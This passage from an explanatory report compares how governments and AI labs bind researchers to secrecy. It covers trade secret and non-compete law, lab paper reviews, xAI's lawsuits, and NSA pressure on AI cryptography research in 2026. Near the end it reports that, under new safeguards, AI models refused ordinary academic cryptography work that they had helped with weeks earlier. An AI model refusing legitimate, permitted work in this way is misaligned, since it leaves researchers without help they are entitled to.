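Finally, the owner must prove misappropriation, which means that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission. The statutory definitions, published by GovInfo (2021), cover a person who had a duty to "limit the use" of a secret as well as one who had a duty not to reveal it. They would cover the radar engineer who quietly designs a better jammer, if her old employer were a private company and could prove what she had done. The same definitions exclude reverse engineering and "independent derivation", so a rival lab that finds the same method through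 its own experiments has not misappropriated it.

Trade secret law can protect information that a former employee has only memorized. Robert Martin, a pension analyst in Ohio, left his firm without taking any documents and persuaded fifteen of its clients, whose names he remembered, to switch to him. In 2008 the Ohio Supreme Court held him liable because the law protected the client list whether he had copied it or memorized it. His firm could easily see which clients had left. Knowing that an approach doesn't work can also be a trade secret, but if a former researcher used that knowledge at a rival lab, the old lab would have to detect that its rival had skipped an experiment.

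A trade secret owner that wins in court can recover its own losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty. A judge can add up to twice that amount if the defendant acted willfully and maliciously. These sums could be far larger than the royalties Frank Snepp had to give up, but the CIA had to prove only that he had published without submitting his book for review. The worst trade secret cases can also be prosecuted as crimes.

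### Can a judge stop someone from taking the job?

An owner may be unable to prove that a rival has used its secret until the damage is done. Some employers have therefore asked judges to act earlier, arguing that a person in a similar job will inevitably use what she knows.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. PepsiCo mainly argued that he could not help relying on its plans in making decisions for Quaker. The federal appeals court in Chicago, applying Illinois law, agreed that he would rely on them unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It upheld an order that kept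 him out of the new job for about five months and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets.

The same reasoning would fit many AI researchers well, since someone who knows that an experiment failed can hardly forget it when planning the next one. But the judges also had a reason to distrust Redmond, who had misled PepsiCo about whether he had accepted Quaker's offer. Later courts have disagreed about whether a worrying overlap between two jobs is enough for an injunction when the employee has been honest.

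California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine entirely. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), Douglas Whyte had handled Schlage's sales to Home Depot before joining a competitor, Kwikset. A state appeals court refused to presume that he would use Schlage's secrets. It objected that the doctrine gives the employer an after-the-fact non-compete that the employee never agreed to. Beck Reed Riden adds that under California law, neither possessing a trade secret nor the prospect of using it, however likely, is misappropriation.

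Congress considered both traditions when it wrote the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and it mostly sided with California. A federal judge may issue an order against threatened misappropriation, but the order may not prevent a person from taking a job. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of a threat and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law that protects the right to practice a trade. A judge could therefore keep a researcher off one project because she had copied files on her last day or lied about where she was going. The Act gives the judge very little basis for restricting a researcher who left openly and took only what she remembered.

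The Act left state law in place, so PepsiCo could still bring its old claim under Illinois law. But most of the leading American labs are in California, where such a claim wouldn't help them.

### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete avoids the problem of proving that a departing researcher used a secret, or even that she knows a particular one. The old employer only needs to show that she joined a rival too soon and that the non-compete is enforceable.

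California almost never enforces agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A statute from 1872 voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In 2008 the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for restraints that seem reasonable. Since January 2024 California has also declared such terms unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them, and has let workers sue employers that try to use them.

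Non-compete law varies widely among other states. New York judges enforce reasonable non-competes, using much the same test that Justice Stevens wanted to apply to Snepp. In 2025 Florida passed a law that supports non-competes of up to four years for many well-paid employees. A lab could in theory locate in a state that enforces non-competes, but it would then have to persuade researchers to move there even though the law would make it harder for them to leave the lab.

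The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to replace this patchwork with a national ban. In April 2024 it adopted a rule that would have voided nearly all non-competes, which it estimated covered about 30 million Americans. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, under new leadership. It now challenges individual employers instead, starting with a pet cremation company that had imposed non-competes on almost all its staff. The rule's defeat changed little for AI researchers in California, because state law already protected them.

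Britain restricts departing employees more than California does. Its courts, like New York's, enforce reasonable non-competes, including those that protect trade secrets. Employers can also put a departing employee on garden leave, a notice period during which she is paid but may not work for either her old employer or a new one. She is still an employee during that period, so she still owes her employer a duty of loyalty.

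Google DeepMind, based in London, has used both. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had six-month non-competes, that some senior researchers had year-long ones, and that some of these people stayed on the payroll while they waited. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who was by then a Microsoft executive, wrote publicly that staff contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape. He was recruiting for a rival, so he had reasons to publicize their complaints.

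DeepMind's one-year noncompete is shorter than the thirty months a former CIA officer must wait before advising a friendly foreign government, but it covers moves to competitors at home or abroad, which matter most to a lab. A researcher who moved from London to San Francisco during that year might ask a California court to declare the noncompete void. It is unclear what would happen if a British judge had already ordered her to comply with it.

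The British rules on non-competes may change. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed limiting them to three months but never passed the limit into law. In November 2025 the Labour government asked for views on several options, including a shorter limit and a complete ban. A three-month limit would remove most of the protection DeepMind gets from non-competes, though the lab could lengthen its notice periods instead.

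### How labs review their own researchers' papers

The labs also have their own version of prepublication review, which applies to current employees and has become stricter as research has become more valuable.

Google's review of its researchers' papers attracted attention in 2020, when managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it a day before a deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters later reported that Google had added an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least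 three papers.

Commercial secrecy has since become a more common reason to hold work back. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, partly because of competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind researchers, reported that the lab had tightened its rules on publishing. It said DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind today publishing the transformer paper, the 2017 work by Google researchers that introduced the design behind modern chatbots. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

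Other labs took similar steps. In October 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had added further review of papers from its long-established research group, which had been known for its openness. The change upset Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who left the company soon after, though he had other disagreements with it.

A DeepMind researcher who writes a paper on a cheaper way to train models cannot show it to outsiders right away, and neither can a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who writes an article on a missile test. The agency should answer the analyst within thirty business days, although it can miss that target. The researcher may have to wait six months, even if everyone likes her paper.

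The agency looks mainly for classified passages, while the lab can refuse a whole paper because it would help a competitor or embarrass the company. If the analyst disagrees, she can appeal to a different official and then go to court. The researcher has fewer rights while she works at the lab. She can argue with her managers, but the First Amendment restricts only governments, and her employer owns the results.

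A researcher who leaves DeepMind still can't publish her old results, but she no longer has to send it her new papers for review. A former CIA analyst must keep submitting her work for life. The researcher's new lab will review what she writes, but to protect its own secrets, and its reviewers would not recognize most of DeepMind's. A lab that wanted the CIA's power over former staff would have to ask them to show it their unpublished work, and no new employer would willingly let them show that to a competitor.

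### xAI's lawsuits

Courts have had one good opportunity to decide what a lab must prove when its researchers join a rival. In August 2025 xAI sued Li, alleging that he copied its entire source code to a personal account before leaving for OpenAI, and that he admitted taking secrets. He denies wrongdoing. The FBI had searched his home and seized phones and computers the day before xAI sued.

Judge Rita Lin quickly granted xAI much of what it asked for. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which she signed on September 2, required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to fourteen days so that experts could find and delete xAI's files. It forbade him to use or disclose any of the company's confidential information. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other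 competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that the files were gone.

The order resembles a temporary non-compete, but it was based on Li's confidentiality agreement and on evidence about files. Its ban on the job would have ended once those files were deleted, even though Li would still have remembered what he knew. The order is also a weak precedent because, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue some kind of order.

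xAI had much less success against OpenAI, which it sued that September. It pointed out that eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied confidential material while negotiating their new jobs, and both had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted the files before he started work there and that Li had never started at all, because it had withdrawn his offer.

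Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Even assuming that xAI's factual allegations were true, as she had to, she found that they described what the employees had done, not what OpenAI had done. She wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees" (quoted in heise online's *No plausible claim*). Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early success against Li also hurt its second case, because the order had kept him out of OpenAI and he had no chance to use anything there.

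The next version of the complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in a training technique he understood and wanted to learn its secrets. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that xAI's theory could make any of them liable for doing so. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reported that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers even knew he might have done so. Li's own case was still active then.

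xAI filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on July 13. The same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, on the ground that the company had sued in bad faith, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Judges rarely make such awards, because a weak case is not necessarily a dishonest one.

Lin's rulings suggest that xAI's case could have gone forward with evidence that a recruiter had told candidates to bring files, that a job offer depended on doing so, or that xAI's methods had turned up in OpenAI's systems. Apple alleges something closer to this in a suit over hardware designs that it filed against OpenAI on July 10. It says that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple executive, told Apple staff to bring prototypes to "show and tell" sessions at their interviews, and that another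 former Apple employee kept his Apple laptop and used it to download confidential documents. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets.

Evidence from inside a rival's systems is the hardest to get. A trade secret owner normally sees the rival's internal records only after its case has survived a motion to dismiss, but it needs some sign that the rival used the secret to survive that motion. Lin refused to give xAI a six-month pause to investigate.

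Judges sometimes infer that a new employer is using a rival's secrets from what can be seen of its product. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused former executives of taking its code to a new firm, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert thought nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code would require it. The judge granted an injunction.

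Frontier labs rarely leave such clear traces. They all release more capable models every few months, so a sudden improvement proves little, and OpenAI had large research teams long before Li interviewed there. Even the developers can't say exactly which training choice produced which ability. Tishler thinks circumstantial evidence may never settle the question in some cases.

And xAI had relatively good evidence, since it could point to uploads, device records and messages to a recruiter. A researcher who takes only what she remembers leaves no such evidence.

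### Former spies as security staff

The labs have also begun to hire people who used to protect government secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The increase is large, though the figures come from Revelio Labs, an employment data firm, and probably depend on which security jobs it counts as counterintelligence.

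Some of the new staff watch their colleagues. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation which found that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and tented areas in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter its Superintelligence Lab's building. Anthropic told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure staff after they join.

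In autumn 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

These teams can limit what each employee learns, notice large downloads and spot a colleague whom a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit. Their work helps keep secrets from spies and may also provide the records that a lab needs in court. They can do much less about a researcher who resigns honestly, hands back her laptop and joins a competitor the next week.

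### Government and private controls compared

| | Former US intelligence officer | Researcher who leaves a lab in California | Researcher who leaves a lab in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret | Prepublication review for life; injunction, loss of earnings or prosecution | No review by the old lab after leaving; civil suit for breach of contract or misappropriation | The same, under British law |
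| Passing it on privately | Lifelong NDA; prosecution; for covered posts, a ban or thirty-month wait on work for foreign governments | Civil suit against the leaver, and against a new employer that induced the breach or knew of it; prosecution in serious cases | Civil suit; possibly a non-compete or garden leave, up to a year at DeepMind |
| Using it in the next job | No clear ban in the NDAs; limits on work for foreign governments, but usually none on work for American companies | Use is unlawful, but the old lab must prove it; no non-compete | Use is unlawful, but hard to prove; a non-compete or garden leave can delay it |

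## Can a government impose secrecy on knowledge made in a private lab?

A researcher who develops a new training method at a private lab has not made the bargain that binds a CIA officer to lifelong secrecy. She has received nothing from the government, and the method belongs to her employer. To bind her as tightly as the officer, a government would need to offer her something in exchange or rely on a law that applies without her consent. American officials have tried both approaches since the 1940s, mostly with nuclear physics and cryptography.

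### What the classification order allows

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, or if others produce it for the government. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. The NSA did not originate a private lab's discovery, so it can't gain control of the discovery just by deciding that it matters.

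The order's exemption for science protects private labs far less than the ownership condition does. The exemption forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security". Most work on how neural networks learn would probably qualify, but a new way to break a common cipher would not, since the order lists cryptology among the subjects that officials may classify.

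Suppose a lab finds a flaw in a cipher and reports it to the NSA, whose analysts then work out which foreign governments are vulnerable. The agency can classify its own analysis but not the lab's notes. A researcher who has signed nothing with the government can take her knowledge of the flaw to another lab, subject only to her duties to her old employer.

A president could delete the ownership condition without asking Congress. Presidents have replaced or amended the classification rules many times since 1951, though none appears to have changed these provisions since Barack Obama issued the current order in 2009. The Biden administration worked on a replacement but never issued one.

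Deleting the condition would not by itself bind private citizens, because the order only instructs officials. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and a lab could make a similar argument about its research. Prosecutors might try the Espionage Act, which also covers unclassified defense information, but only if the government has held it closely. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had compiled them from sources that the government had not tried to keep secret. A lab's unpublished method, unlike Heine's sources, is not public, but the government would struggle to show that it had closely held information it never possessed.

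### Contracts and conditions

The simplest way around the problem is to give lab researchers some government secrets. By July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Researchers who need classified information for such work must get clearances and sign the same forms as other contractors. They then have a lifelong duty to protect what the government shows them and any classified results they produce for it.

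The duty does not cover the rest of the lab's research. Federal contractor rules let officials classify a company's own information only if it incorporates classified information the company received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The government could buy such an interest in an important method, but the lab would have to agree to sell.

In practice, a lab's own findings can become hard to separate from government secrets. A cleared researcher might learn from the NSA that one family of ciphers is weaker than outsiders believe, and then choose to study that family for her lab. Her results might derive from a government secret, and if she has signed Form 4414, she would have to submit any paper about them for review. A lab can limit this problem by keeping its cleared staff on a separate team, but it would then lose their help elsewhere. Clearing many researchers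 would give the government influence over much more of a lab's work without any new law.

The government could also make secrecy a condition of something else that labs want, such as time on a government supercomputer or permission to sell a product. Courts have accepted some such bargains. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. But it also held that a pesticide maker could not demand payment for data it had submitted to get a license, knowing that the agency might disclose them.

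Conditions on speech are harder to defend. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause requiring Stanford University's scientists to get approval before publishing preliminary results from artificial-heart research under a $1.5 million contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require private groups to declare opposition to prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS, because the condition affected their speech outside the program the money paid for.

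A secrecy condition is therefore legally safest when it covers only what the government supplied or paid for. The NSA could probably insist on secrecy for anything a lab learned from the agency's own code-breakers. If the lab had merely used a government computer once, the agency would have much more trouble requiring every researcher there to submit her writing for review for life. Federal law does not appear to require a license to train or sell an AI model, so Congress would probably have to create one before officials could attach conditions to it.

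### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions without the inventor's consent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the government can renew it indefinitely. Inventors who obey can ask for compensation. The penalties for disobeying can include loss of the right to a patent and up to two years in prison.

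About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years, according to figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Most cover inventions the government helped pay for, but a few dozen new ones each year apply to private inventors.

The Act would cover few of the AI labs' most important secrets, because it depends on someone applying for a patent. The government normally publishes patent applications after eighteen months, so a lab with a valuable and easily hidden training method has good reason not to file one. If a researcher then carries that method to a rival in her head, the Patent Office has no application to act on.

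### Restricted Data and the H-bomb article

Congress went much further for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, Restricted Data includes all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own may not share it. She can be sentenced to life in prison if she passes it on intending to harm the United States or help another country.

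The government has occasionally applied this law to private companies. Around 1970 KMS Fusion, a Michigan firm, wanted to study laser-driven fusion with its own money. The Atomic Energy Commission let it proceed only under a contract that gave officials control over classification. One of the firm's leading scientists had been a consultant to the commission, so the government could also argue that the firm was building on official secrets. The work of Silex, an Australian company, was closer to purely private research. Silex had developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and the American and Australian governments classified parts of its technology in 2001. Both companies had reason to cooperate because they needed official permission to do business, and neither challenged the law's constitutionality in court.

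In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance. Morland had pieced the design together from published material, tours of weapons plants and interviews, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. After a draft reached the Energy Department, officials offered to help rewrite it without the parts they considered secret. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

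Judge Robert Warren blocked Morland's article in March 1979. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers. The Papers were a history of past decisions, but the article contained technical details that might help another country get the bomb sooner. Congress had also expressly allowed injunctions against the release of Restricted Data, while no statute had authorized one against the newspapers in 1971. Warren admitted he might be wrong, but thought wrongly silencing a magazine would do less damage than helping to cause a nuclear war.

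The magazine appealed. Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, then described much of what he had worked out about the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16, three days after the appeals court had heard the case. The government dropped its case the next day because it could no longer keep the design secret. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether Congress can make a citizen's own ideas secret, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

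The only ruling in the government's favor was a preliminary one by a single trial judge, and no later court has to follow it. Still, it suggests that judges may accept a law that imposes secrecy if Congress has defined the subject precisely and the possible harm is enormous.

A similar law for AI would be harder to write. The design of a hydrogen bomb has few civilian uses, and experts can usually tell which facts are part of it. Frontier labs mostly want to protect algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running AI models better. A method that makes a model better at code-breaking will often make it better at medical advice too. A law that covered all such methods would put much of the industry's ordinary research under government control, while one that covered only code-breaking results would leave the training methods unrestricted. Labs would probably also demand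 compensation for trade secrets they could no longer use or sell.

A secrecy law would have to cover use as well as disclosure. The Atomic Energy Act's main secrecy offenses concern communicating or acquiring Restricted Data, so a law copied from them would fail to cover use, as the intelligence agencies' nondisclosure agreements do. Congress could borrow the word "uses" from the statute that protects government codes, but prosecutors would then have the same difficulty proving use as a lab that sues a former employee.

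### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

The closest precedent for controlling AI research is the NSA's attempt to control academic cryptography. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Three researchers at MIT found a practical version the next year. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt stronger codes and that academics would publish ways to break the ones Americans used.

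In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that presenting cryptographic research at its international meetings might break export laws. Meyer said he was writing as a private member. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Hellman but were less sure they could protect his graduate students, so he presented the students' papers himself at a conference that October.

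In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, privately told the White House science adviser that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional. The rules gave officials too much discretion and provided no prompt review by a judge.

Secrecy orders were no more successful. That spring the government imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and another on Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for radios. Davida and Nicolai complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

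Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried to negotiate. He suggested that the NSA should have authority over cryptography like the Energy Department's authority over nuclear research. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group of academics and an NSA lawyer. The NSA wanted a law requiring authors to submit papers for review before publication.

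In February 1981 the group instead recommended a voluntary system, in which nobody would have to submit a paper or accept a change. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography, and the agency would promptly return them with reasons for any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for advice. The NSA's director would choose two of its members and the president's science adviser the other three. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary restraint would damage civilian research and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

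Some researchers sent in their papers, and the agency seems to have asked for changes only rarely. Others ignored the arrangement, which faded as the field grew and more researchers worked abroad. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox agreed and kept its promise, but the paper had already gone to outside reviewers. One of them, who had made no such promise, passed it to John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist, who put it on the internet.

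Britain's experience was similar, although its researchers were cleared government staff. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, discovered the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, apparently without leaks, but the MIT researchers found the method independently only four years after he did.

### Bernstein and the export rules

The NSA had more success limiting the spread of encryption software, which the government treated as a weapon for export purposes. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995, after they repeatedly refused to clear the program for publication.

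Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech, because people use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government moved the rules to the Commerce Department, but she struck those down too. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one, because officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend their refusals before a judge. In 1965 the Supreme Court had required Maryland's film censors to decide promptly and to defend their refusals in court.

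The appeals court withdrew that decision when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000 the government loosened the rules, and the case went back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after officials said they had no plans to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another federal appeals court had ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. But the Supreme Court has never decided how far the government can control private cryptographic research.

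Bernstein and the *Progressive* editors wanted to publish, and their strongest arguments were about the public's right to read their work. A researcher who wants to use a secret method for a competitor without publishing it could not easily make those arguments. Courts might therefore accept a restriction on private transfers more readily than one on publication, although they have had few opportunities to rule on this.

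### The pauses of 2026

AI models have revived the NSA's old worry. At first the labs published their findings. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack affected any system in use.

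Private talks with the government had begun by then or soon after. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

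Reuters reported on December 6 that all three had done so. The story, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two anonymous sources who said that Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. One of them also said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. On November 30, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, a basis for newer codes. If it had paused by then, it was still publishing at least some of its earlier findings.

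The NSA was also considering rules that would go much further. People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant code-breaking findings first, and labs would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in ciphers. The agency had shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. It described them only as under consideration, though some later coverage treated them as settled.

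On December 5, the day before the Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

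Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, made that argument. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since engineers need time to repair them. It distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, because people come to trust codes that have survived attacks, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of public-key cryptography supports her point about containing discoveries.

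Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more willing to let officials decide. In a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government should decide how to conduct it and "who sees what when". A government could control access to findings without slowing the work, so this does not quite contradict the joint statement. Altman also called encryption something of a special case, so he was not endorsing government control of AI research in general.

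On December 8, the NSA responded in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping the labs defend themselves against foreign intelligence services targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

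| Measure | Position on December 8, 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in cryptography research | Anonymous sources say three labs paused at the NSA's request; the labs' joint statement does not mention it | Apparently voluntary |
| Limits on access to findings, and secrecy about methods | Announced by Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Limits on what customers can do with models | Announced by Anthropic and OpenAI; the NSA is reportedly considering limits of its own | Voluntary so far |
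| Clearances for researchers | Reportedly under consideration | Unknown |
| First look for the NSA | Reportedly under consideration | Unknown |

The voluntary measures are already affecting outsiders. Around December 8, Anthropic announced new safeguards against research into breaking widely used cryptography and acknowledged that they would block some legitimate work, according to *US surveillance agency pledges to work with AI firms against foreign actors* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, had heard from colleagues that AI models were refusing to help with ordinary academic research they would have helped with weeks earlier. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Grubbs accepted that the safety concerns were legitimate but warned that the NSA could "win the next Crypto War without firing a shot".

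His warning has a legal basis, since the First Amendment restricts the government and not a company that decides what its own model will do. A cryptographer who could have challenged a government licensing office, as Bernstein did, may have no claim against Anthropic unless the government coerced the company. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from pressuring booksellers with official notices about "objectionable" books. In 2024 it confirmed that officials may not threaten private companies into suppressing speech, though they may try to persuade them. The academics would have to show that the NSA had threatened the labs, which would be difficult when the discussions are secret. VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so the labs may have reason to cooperate even without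 a threat.

Critics also doubt that the proposals would work. Labs employ many foreign researchers, and the government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, so a clearance rule could shut people out of research they had begun. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes the security researcher Christopher Soghoian, who said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that if fewer researchers look for weaknesses, Americans could be more exposed to attackers who find them first.

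Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) notes that the legal authority for a clearance rule is unclear. The government often requires clearances for work on its own secrets but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Export controls cover some technical know-how, but they don't give the government a general power to decide who may do research inside an American company. If a researcher had to sign a lifelong secrecy agreement to continue her lab's own work, the government would be giving her nothing in return except permission to do what she could already lawfully do. Marchetti's exit oath had a similar weakness. The NSA could strengthen its position by sharing its own code-breaking secrets with the researchers it cleared, but this would increase the number of secrets at risk when one of them changed jobs.

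A requirement to give the NSA a first look might be easier to impose. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make AI developers report the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed it. Reporting a finding to the NSA would not by itself make it secret, so a lab could presumably still publish it unless the agency also had the power to object. No published account explains whether the agency would have that power, or whether a cleared researcher would stay bound after moving to another lab.

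## Would lifelong controls slow the spread of know-how between AI labs?

A lifelong duty of secrecy is most useful when a secret would otherwise last a long time. An informant's name can be dangerous to reveal even after fifty years. The methods that frontier labs want to protect usually stay secret for much less time, because rivals are looking for the same methods and often find them. The value of binding AI researchers for life therefore depends on how fast these methods already spread and how much of that spread comes from people changing jobs.

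### What an algorithmic secret is

An algorithmic secret might be an unpublished network design, a better way to clean training data, an inexpensive adjustment after the main training, or a way to run the finished model at lower cost. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND, that such secrets vary widely in size. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorize, but some of the most valuable ideas are small. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through a conversation at a party.

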